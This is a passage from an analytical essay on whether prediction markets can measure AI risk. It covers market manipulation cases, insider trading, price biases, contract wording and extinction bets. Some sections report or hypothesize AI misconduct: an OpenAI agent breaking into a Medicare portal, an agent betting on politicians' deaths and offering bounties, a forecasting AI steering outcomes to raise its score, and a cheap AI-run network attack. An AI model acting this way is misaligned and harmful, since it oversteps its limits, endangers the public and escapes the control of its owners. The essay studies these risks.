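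The Institute for the Study of War called the edit unauthorized and removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, but the institute did not confirm this, and no one has shown publicly who made the edit or whether that person had a bet. The institute now marks its map as provisional while staff are working on it, and it objects to any use of its maps for betting. An agency that investigates AI incidents could easily end up in the same position, since an exchange doesn't need the agency's consent to settle contract D with its findings.

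Other bettors threatened a journalist to try to make him change his report. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit a forest about 500 metres from houses in the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh, and hurt nobody. Fabian reported the strike in the Times of Israel, and describes the threats in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026). More than $14 million had been bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Missiles that Israel intercepted didn't count, so people who had bet on "no" needed him to write that only debris had landed.

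They began by asking politely for a correction. Then somebody circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. Another journalist was offered a share of the winnings by an acquaintance for persuading Fabian to change the report. Finally, a man who called himself Haim sent messages about Fabian's parents and siblings, said the report would cost his group $900,000, and promised to spend at least as much "to finish you". Fabian told the Washington Post that he had at least considered revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He left it unchanged and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket banned the accounts. People did real harm by making these threats to win an event contract, even though the bet was not the reason the missile was fired.

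The most profitable known manipulation, of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, is also the clearest case of a design change stopping manipulation. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, so some of the 821 accounts could be innocent. In August 2026 Polymarket stopped settling the contracts on the Bitcoin price at a single instant and began using an average, which soon covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The researchers applied their method to the 79 days before the change and found 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the manipulated periods. In the 79 days after the change, the same accounts made $8,000.

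Independent monitoring would do something similar for contract A, so the only way left to cheat would be to affect the outage itself. Bettors couldn't heat Paris by four degrees or capture a Ukrainian town, so people who wanted to cheat on those contracts had to fake the record. An outage is much easier to cause. The lack of sabotage on prediction markets so far may be partly because people have been betting on events that are hard to cause.

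### How much a clean record proves

Investigators caught Santos and Sergei W. because both left obvious traces. A saboteur who makes an outage look like an accident, or an engineer who takes too long over a repair, would not appear in any list of cases. Statistical screening is of limited help. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* discusses a method that flags Polymarket accounts which open shortly before an event, trade only on that event and then leave. It flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of about $2,800. The paper treats this number as an upper limit on the accounts that fit the pattern of an informed trader, because cautious but honest traders may also open a new account for each event. Nobody knows how many of the 1,950 had inside information, or whether any of them influenced the event.

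The record is also short. Stakes on older markets were small, and prediction markets have offered large sums on many subjects for only two or three years. In that time people have tampered with a weather sensor, falsified a war map and threatened a journalist. Some traders are therefore willing to break rules, but they have had hardly any real-money contracts on AI harm to bet on.

Even a long record without a case would prove little about markets on rare catastrophes. In the invented example used earlier, a market on a catastrophe stopped being worthwhile if it added a 1-in-4,000 chance per year that somebody would cause one. If a thousand markets each carried that risk for a year, there would still be a 78% chance that nobody caused a catastrophe. It would take about 12,000 market-years for that chance to fall to 5%.

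Outages are easier to study. The market on them stopped being worthwhile at one extra outage every two years, and at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of going six years without a case. Unlike a trial of contract C, a trial of contract A could therefore give regulators useful evidence within a decade, provided that investigators could recognize a deliberate outage.

### When an attack costs $168

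All of these cases happened when causing serious harm took skill, time or physical risk. AI is reducing the skill and time needed for some kinds of attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

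Suppose an attack raises the chance of an outage by 50 percentage points, which adds 50 cents to the value of each contract the attacker holds. As before, the attack is profitable once the total gain exceeds its cost plus the expected punishment. The table compares the institute's figure with an invented price of $20,000 for hiring a human expert.

| Expected punishment | Contracts needed if the attack costs $20,000 | Contracts needed if it costs $168 |
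| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40,000 | 336 |
| $1,000 | 42,000 | 2,336 |
| $100,000 | 240,000 | 200,336 |

The cheaper attack makes little difference to people who expect a heavy punishment. But somebody who expects none, perhaps because the local police take no interest in foreign computer crime, would need over 99% fewer contracts to make the attack worthwhile. A limit of 1,000 contracts, which was enough to deter the repair engineer, would no longer deter this attacker. The exchange would have to rely much more on identity checks, delayed payouts and the police.

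A gang that can demand a large ransom from a hospital will hardly care about a few hundred dollars from a bet. The payout matters more when attackers can't collect a ransom or bet against a share price, as with the Medicare portal. Cheap attacks would make many such targets worth attacking. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities first, and it is unclear which side will gain more. So $168 is a sign that attacks are getting cheaper, but a poor estimate of the cost of shutting down a defended water system.

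Tampering with a sensor still requires someone to be there, but software can increasingly hire a person to do it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents can pay people to carry out tasks. It found direct evidence that people used the site's automated tools to post fraudulent jobs. It found only suggestive evidence that agents were hiring on their own initiative, because a human could have been controlling the accounts.

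An AI agent might also do the trading. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that bets on the deaths of politicians and then offers a reward for killing them. This is close to Bell's scheme, with a program as the organizer. There seems to be no published test of whether AI agents will try to cause the events they have bet on, although it would be easy enough to run one with play money and simulated events.

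In theory, even an AI system that only makes forecasts might have an incentive to cause harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that strictly proper scoring rules pay more, on average, when the outcome is closer to certain. Under the simple quadratic rule from the last section, before the extra dollar, an honest forecaster earns an average of 75 cents when the chance of an outage is 50%, and $1 when an outage is either certain or impossible. So a forecaster who can influence the outcome gains by making an outage either more certain or less possible than it was at 50%. Preventing the outage earns as much as causing it but is harder, because it means ruling out every way the system could fail rather than bringing about just one. A model trained on past events, which it couldn't affect, might still learn to seek high scores in this way once it could influence the outcome.

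*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can keep such forecasts as accurate as the sponsor wants. That accuracy is little reassurance if the forecaster, like Alice, makes the forecast come true. The paper leaves open how much effort an AI forecaster would put into gaining influence over the world.

OpenAI's agent had no bet to win when it broke into the Medicare portal. An agent whose owner has told it to make money on contract A would have a more direct reason to interfere with a public service. The threat of prison would not deter it, and its owner might not know what it was doing. An exchange could extend Kalshi's rule on influence to software and bar agents from trading on contracts about systems they can access. To enforce this, the exchange would need to know what each agent can access,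 and OpenAI took about eight weeks to find out what its own agent had accessed in the Medicare case.

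## Would the prices tell us anything about AI risk?

Even a small risk of sabotage is hard to justify if nobody learns anything from the prices. Prediction markets have forecast interest rates and inflation well, but rate decisions and inflation figures come out every month or so, and traders can study plenty of public data before they bet. Serious AI incidents are rare, and people disagree about what counts as one. Much of the best information also belongs to companies that forbid their staff to trade on it.

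### What the accuracy studies found

The best recent evidence for the markets is a Federal Reserve working paper, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), which compares Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the forecasts economists normally use. On the day of each release, Kalshi's mean forecast of headline inflation was off by an average of 0.069 percentage points, against 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, both were off by an average of 0.070. Kalshi did slightly worse on unemployment, but the difference could easily be chance.

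On the day of each Fed meeting, the interest-rate decision that Kalshi's traders considered most likely was the one the Fed made. The futures market was nearly as accurate. It was wrong only in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards a half-point cut. Five months before a meeting, Kalshi was about as accurate as the professionals whom the New York Fed surveys.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) covered a much wider range of subjects. They collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025 and found that events with higher prices happened more often, roughly in proportion to the price. Prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But they only examined prices from the last ten days before closing, whereas contract C, on a thousand deaths from AI, would run for three years.

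A review in the magazine Asterisk (2026) examined whether the markets are useful to people who don't bet. Its author selected 6,797 markets that might help somebody make a decision, from about 194,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket. Markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but there was no significant relationship between trading and accuracy in shorter ones. The useful markets stopped getting more accurate in early 2025. The author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and so has a commercial reason to find fault with markets, but also built Google's current internal prediction market and admits to having been optimistic about them for years.

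The review found a few dozen markets on AI, with a combined trading volume of $25 million, mostly on which company would have the best model by a certain date. It concluded that they were too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. More worryingly for supporters of early warnings, it found that the markets are useful for monitoring risks but not for detecting them, because too few people trade until a story is already big. By that reasoning, a contract on the Medicare breach would not have become busy until late September, when the breach was in the news.

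*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that averaging across subjects can hide large differences in how accurate the prices are. A good record on inflation is therefore weak evidence that prices would be accurate on AI risk.

### Why 2 cents may not mean 2%

People who buy cheap contracts tend to lose money, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers who paid less than 10 cents per contract on Kalshi lost over 60% of their money. If contract C followed that average, a price of 2 cents would correspond to a probability of about 0.8%.

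The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on the averaging method. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades and compared what buyers paid with what the contracts paid out.

| Purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket | Average return | What 2 cents would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All money pooled | −19.3% | 1.6% |
| Each market counts equally | −6.3% | 1.9% |
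| Each group of related markets counts equally | +4.1% | 2.1% |
| Technology only, each market counts equally | −20.7% | 1.6% |

The first estimate is so uncertain that the true return could be positive. The last column is a rough extrapolation, because it applies an average over all cheap contracts to one price. Still, if nobody can say whether a 2-cent price means a 0.8% or a 2.1% chance, a regulator can't rely on the difference between a 1-cent contract and a 2-cent one.

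Bürgi and colleagues recount a simple theoretical model by the economist Charles Manski that gives an even wider range. If every trader stakes everything on the side they prefer, a price of *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 2 cents, that range is 0.04% to 3.96%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied with a model in which the price equals the average belief, but only if traders' beliefs are spread symmetrically around that average. This is implausible for a disaster, because nobody can put the chance below zero, while a worried minority may put it at 20%.

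Kalshi's prices also moved in whole cents throughout the period Bürgi and colleagues studied. Hanson hoped a terrorism market could at least distinguish one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks. With whole-cent prices, a trader would have to pay 1 cent for a contract on either.

For contracts that last for years, the interest that sellers give up may be the largest distortion. Selling contract C at 2 cents earns only about 2% over three years, or 0.7% a year. At a safe interest rate of 4%, the seller's 98 cents would have earned 12 cents. So even a trader who is *certain* that the disaster won't happen should refuse to sell at 2 cents, unless the exchange pays interest on the deposit. The lowest price *p* that this trader should accept solves

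(1 − *p*) × 1.04³ = 1

which gives 11.1 cents. The figure falls as the deadline approaches.

| Time until the contract ends | Lowest price a seller who sees no risk should accept |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | 11.1 cents |
| 2 years | 7.5 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents |
| 1 month | 0.3 cents |

Buyers give up interest too, so a buyer at 11.1 cents has to believe the chance of the disaster is at least 12.5%. If everyone put the chance at 2% and cared only about money, nobody would trade. If some people were much more worried, the contract might trade at 11 cents and then fall towards zero over three years without anyone changing their mind about the risk. An onlooker could easily mistake the falling price for progress in AI safety.

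This has happened on InTrade, an earlier prediction market. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study in which Page and Clemen found that long shots there were overpriced when the closing date was far off but not when it was near.

Thin trading is another source of error. Diercks and colleagues point out that even in Kalshi's busy markets on interest rates, contracts on extreme outcomes often trade so little that their prices go stale. When nobody traded a contract on a given day, the researchers had to use the last price from an earlier day. The typical contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data had attracted $8,982 in total, counting both sides, even after they dropped contracts with less than $1,000. A quoted price for contract C could be weeks old and reflect the opinion of one person with $50.

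### Too few disasters to check against

Researchers check a market's probabilities by grouping events by price and counting how many happened. If the probabilities are right, about one in fifty events priced at 2 cents should happen. This works for inflation because a new figure comes out every month, but catastrophes are too rare to check this way.

Suppose exchanges list 50 separate contracts on AI catastrophes, each at 2 cents, and none of the catastrophes happens. The chance of this result is 36% if the true probability of each catastrophe is 2%, 13% if it is 4%, and 78% if it is 0.5%. So we couldn't tell from 50 contracts whether traders had overestimated the danger fourfold or underestimated it by half. We would need about 450 contracts to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that events priced at 2% really happen 4% of the time. Their outcomes would also have to be independent, which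 is unlikely if most of the world's AI agents run on models from a handful of companies.

In December 2021, a Kalshi contract on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 COVID cases in a week was priced at 3%. The Omicron variant hit a week later, and the contract paid out. Asterisk counts this as a big miss, which is probably fair, since Kalshi's COVID contracts averaged only $8,000 of trading. But if prices are accurate, about three in every hundred events priced at 3% will happen, so this one doesn't prove that the price was wrong.

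Contract A, on an accidental outage, is much easier to check because an exchange could list versions for different industries and months, and would have hundreds of results within a few years. Even then, the record would count a warning that prevented an outage as a false alarm. For example, a water company might see the price rise to 30 cents and fix its agent.

### What counts as "caused by AI"

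The price of a contract is at best the probability that somebody will *rule* that the event happened. For common events this hardly matters. For rare ones it can matter more than the event itself. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and that if it happens, the judge will recognise AI's part in it 60% of the time. Suppose also that if no such catastrophe happens, there is a 1% chance that the judge wrongly blames AI for some other disaster. The contract is then worth

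0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 cents, and more than 60% of that comes from the chance of a mistaken ruling.

Such a contract is hard to word, as the questions on Manifold show. Its market on an incident that costs $1 billion or kills 100 people requires that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". Manifold's examples include a building that collapses because an AI designed it, and a chatbot that persuades a hundred people to kill themselves. The system has to be "sufficiently advanced", so a disaster caused by speech-recognition software wouldn't count. An AI-led cyberattack that takes down Gmail would count only if nobody could have carried it out without AI. That test will become strange as models improve, because skilled people could have carried out many of these attacks too, only more slowly.

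The creator of the market on 2025's incidents left out any such test because it would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation". That market requires only official confirmation that AI was directly involved, but some of its entries require much stronger proof. For example, an incident caused by a misaligned agent counts only if there is unambiguous proof that the system pursued goals its users and developers hadn't intended. One trader told Manifold's users that no incident would ever meet such a standard, and that the ruling "will say more about the resolver than the question". The trader suggested asking "Will I believe that...", or relying on a public database of AI incidents. A database would take the decision away from the market's creator, but it would let the people who maintain it decide bets.

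Two invented disasters show how much a market's wording matters. In the first, a hospital leaves an AI agent unmonitored over a weekend, and the agent changes drug doses and kills 120 patients. In the second, a criminal uses a chatbot to research a poisoning that kills 120 people.

| Question | Unmonitored hospital agent | Poisoning researched with a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | Yes | No, since the AI was only a research assistant |
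| Metaculus, AI malfunction | Probably not, since it excludes human negligence such as poor monitoring | No, since nothing malfunctioned |
| Manifold, incidents of 2025 (ignoring the date) | Yes, unless investigators blame operator error | Yes, as a deadly crime planned with a language model |

None of these wordings is unreasonable, but a newspaper that reported any of the three prices as "the chance of an AI disaster" would mislead its readers. Real money makes disputes over wording worse, because traders who have staked $1 million on the meaning of "operator error" will argue about it much harder than people playing for mana.

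### How the markets compare with other forecasts

The figures from Manifold and Metaculus for smaller disasters are high and inconsistent. For the largest disasters, the Forecasting Research Institute also collected estimates from experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) in a 2022 tournament, in which both groups spent months discussing the risks.

| Event | Source | Probability | As of |
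| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI blamed for 1,000 deaths by end of 2035 | Manifold | 73% | February 2026 |
| AI disaster kills 1,000 people before 2029 | Manifold | 55% | early 2025 |
| AI disaster kills 10,000 people before 2029 | Manifold | 56% | early 2025 |
| AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 | Metaculus | 25% | early 2025 |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Metaculus | 13% | early 2025 |
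| Same | Experts | 12% | 2022 |
| Same | Superforecasters | 2% | 2022 |

The 13% is the product of two Metaculus forecasts, a 33% chance of a disaster on that scale from any cause and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. It is close to the experts' figure, perhaps because people who worry about AI are more likely to answer such questions. The superforecasters put the risk at about a sixth of that, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap between them and the experts. A market price would add another estimate to the table, and nobody would know for decades which was best.

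Real money would at least remove contradictions between prices. In early 2025, Manifold's prices implied that an AI disaster was more likely to kill at least 10,000 people than at least 1,000, which is impossible. With those prices on an exchange, a trader could buy "yes" on a thousand deaths for 55 cents and "no" on ten thousand for 44 cents. The pair costs 99 cents and pays at least $1 whatever happens, so traders would soon close the gap. But consistent prices can still all be too high. Asterisk's reviewer found too few questions in common to compare the real-money platforms with Manifold and Metaculus, and pointed out that the platforms haven't shown that their busy markets beat older methods of forecasting.

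### The people who know most

About 3% of Polymarket traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, according to a study by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung reported in The Jerusalem Post. The study covers 1.72 million accounts and 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. One of the researchers, writing in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, calls this the wisdom of an informed minority.

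Most of that minority seem to be skilled outsiders. The same study flagged the 1,950 suspicious accounts mentioned earlier. According to crypto.news, these suspected insiders moved prices 7 to 12 times as far per dollar as the skilled traders did, but they traded on too few events to explain the accuracy of the whole platform. This is encouraging for markets on inflation, where skilled outsiders can work from public data. It is less encouraging for contract D, on an official finding of a breach, because outsiders had no data on the Medicare breach until September.

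Insiders have been willing to trade. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, looked for Polymarket accounts that staked at least $2,500 on outcomes with odds of 35% or less, typically soon after opening, and then cashed out and disappeared. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 152 such accounts bet on military events, won 97.2% of the time on average, and made $8 million. If the group chose accounts partly because they had cashed out, that would have raised the success rate. But bettors without inside information would have won about a third of such bets at most, and selection alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

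Other traders notice these bets. When one of the accounts bet on US military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, two traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Supporters of markets on AI incidents expect warnings to spread this way, but this one came only hours ahead, and Iran could see the price as easily as anyone else. Golden reports that new accounts also made well-timed bets on the ceasefire of 7 April, and that the White House then warned its staff not to trade on private information.

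OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company hasn't said what the employee bet on. The same report mentions 77 suspicious positions, held in 60 wallets, on events involving OpenAI. So some staff at AI companies will probably risk their jobs to trade on what they know, but there is no sign that any of these bets were about an accident or a danger to the public.

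A price can be far from the truth when only insiders know the answer, as a case at Google shows. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using internal search data to bet on which people would top the company's rankings for the year. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reports that one of his bets was on the musician d4vd, whose chances Polymarket's traders had put near zero. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

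Polymarket and Kalshi once "actively courted" people with inside information, claiming that it made their prices more informative, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. By the end of May, Polymarket had rewritten its rules to bar anyone who might have confidential information about an event or could influence it (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

People who can influence an outcome pose a different problem from people who only have inside information about it. An engineer who can prolong an outage is dangerous even without knowing any secrets. A colleague in another department who has heard that the agent is unreliable could make the price more accurate and has little power to cause harm. Excluding only people with influence would keep that colleague in the market. But companies own their confidential information and will keep forbidding staff to trade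 on it, and American prosecutors have shown that they will bring charges.

According to the CFTC, a price means little if the only people who know anything are barred from trading. Keeping insiders out therefore does the most harm where they could teach the public the most. This is a serious problem for contract D, as the Medicare breach shows. It matters less for contract A, because security firms can test AI agents themselves, and for contract B, because outsiders can follow which criminal groups are using AI. Contract C depends so much on the next three years of AI development that insiders may not know much more than everybody else.

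### Betting on the end of the world

The price of an ordinary contract can't measure the risk of human extinction. If extinction happens, the buyer is dead and can't collect, and otherwise the contract pays nothing. The seller keeps the buyer's money if humanity survives and never has to pay out. Even people who expect extinction should therefore sell, and the price should be near zero however high the risk is.

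Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, tried to get round this on Manifold. Traders in his market bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but the market cancels all bets in 2027. Until then, traders who buy low and sell higher can spend the mana they have made, so they are betting on what other traders will think next year. In early 2025 this market stood at 13%, while another Manifold market on the same question, without the early cancellation, stood at 5%. The gap may be due to the different incentives, or to Yudkowsky's readers being more pessimistic than other users.

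Yudkowsky also made a bet in which the pessimist gets paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave him $100. If unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Had Caplan instead invested the $100 at 2% a year above inflation, it would have grown to about $129. The bet is better than that for Caplan if

200 × (1 − *q*) > 129

where *q* is the chance that the world ends. This holds as long as *q* is below about 35%. If both men cared only about the money, the bet would show that Caplan put the risk below 35% and Yudkowsky put it above.

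The bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who needed cash might accept those terms without worrying about AI at all. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay after thirteen years. Friends and well-known rivals may have that trust, but an exchange for strangers would have to demand a $200 deposit from the pessimist. The pessimist could then no longer spend the money before the world ended, which was the reason for paying them first.

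Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, looked for the same information in the bond market, where the sums are vastly larger. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, since they will need the money less later. Either way, lenders have to be offered more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. A standard formula for the real rate is

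*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *ρ* measures people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 0.5%, *γ* at 1 and growth at 1%, the rate is 1.5%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 3.5%, and an AI boom with 10% growth and no such risk raises it to 10.5%. When the three were writing, long-term real rates were between 1% and 2%. They concluded that investors expected neither outcome in the coming decades.

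Their method avoids some of the problems with event contracts. Nobody has to rule on what AI caused, and a trader who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and collect as soon as other investors become worried, without waiting for a disaster. But that worry has to spread well before the disaster. If AI went wrong suddenly, traders who had foreseen it would never get paid, so they would have had little reason to make the trades that move the price.

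The signal is also hard to read. A rise in rates could mean that investors expect a boom or that they expect to die, and the two call for different policies. Government deficits, ageing populations and central banks all move long-term rates by more than a small risk of extinction would. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could push rates up, whatever the lenders think about safety. Some people might save more because they expect AI to take their jobs and reward shareholders, which would push rates down. The risk of a disaster on the scale of contract C would hardly affect rates, since the prospect of a thousand deaths gives almost nobody a reason to stop saving.
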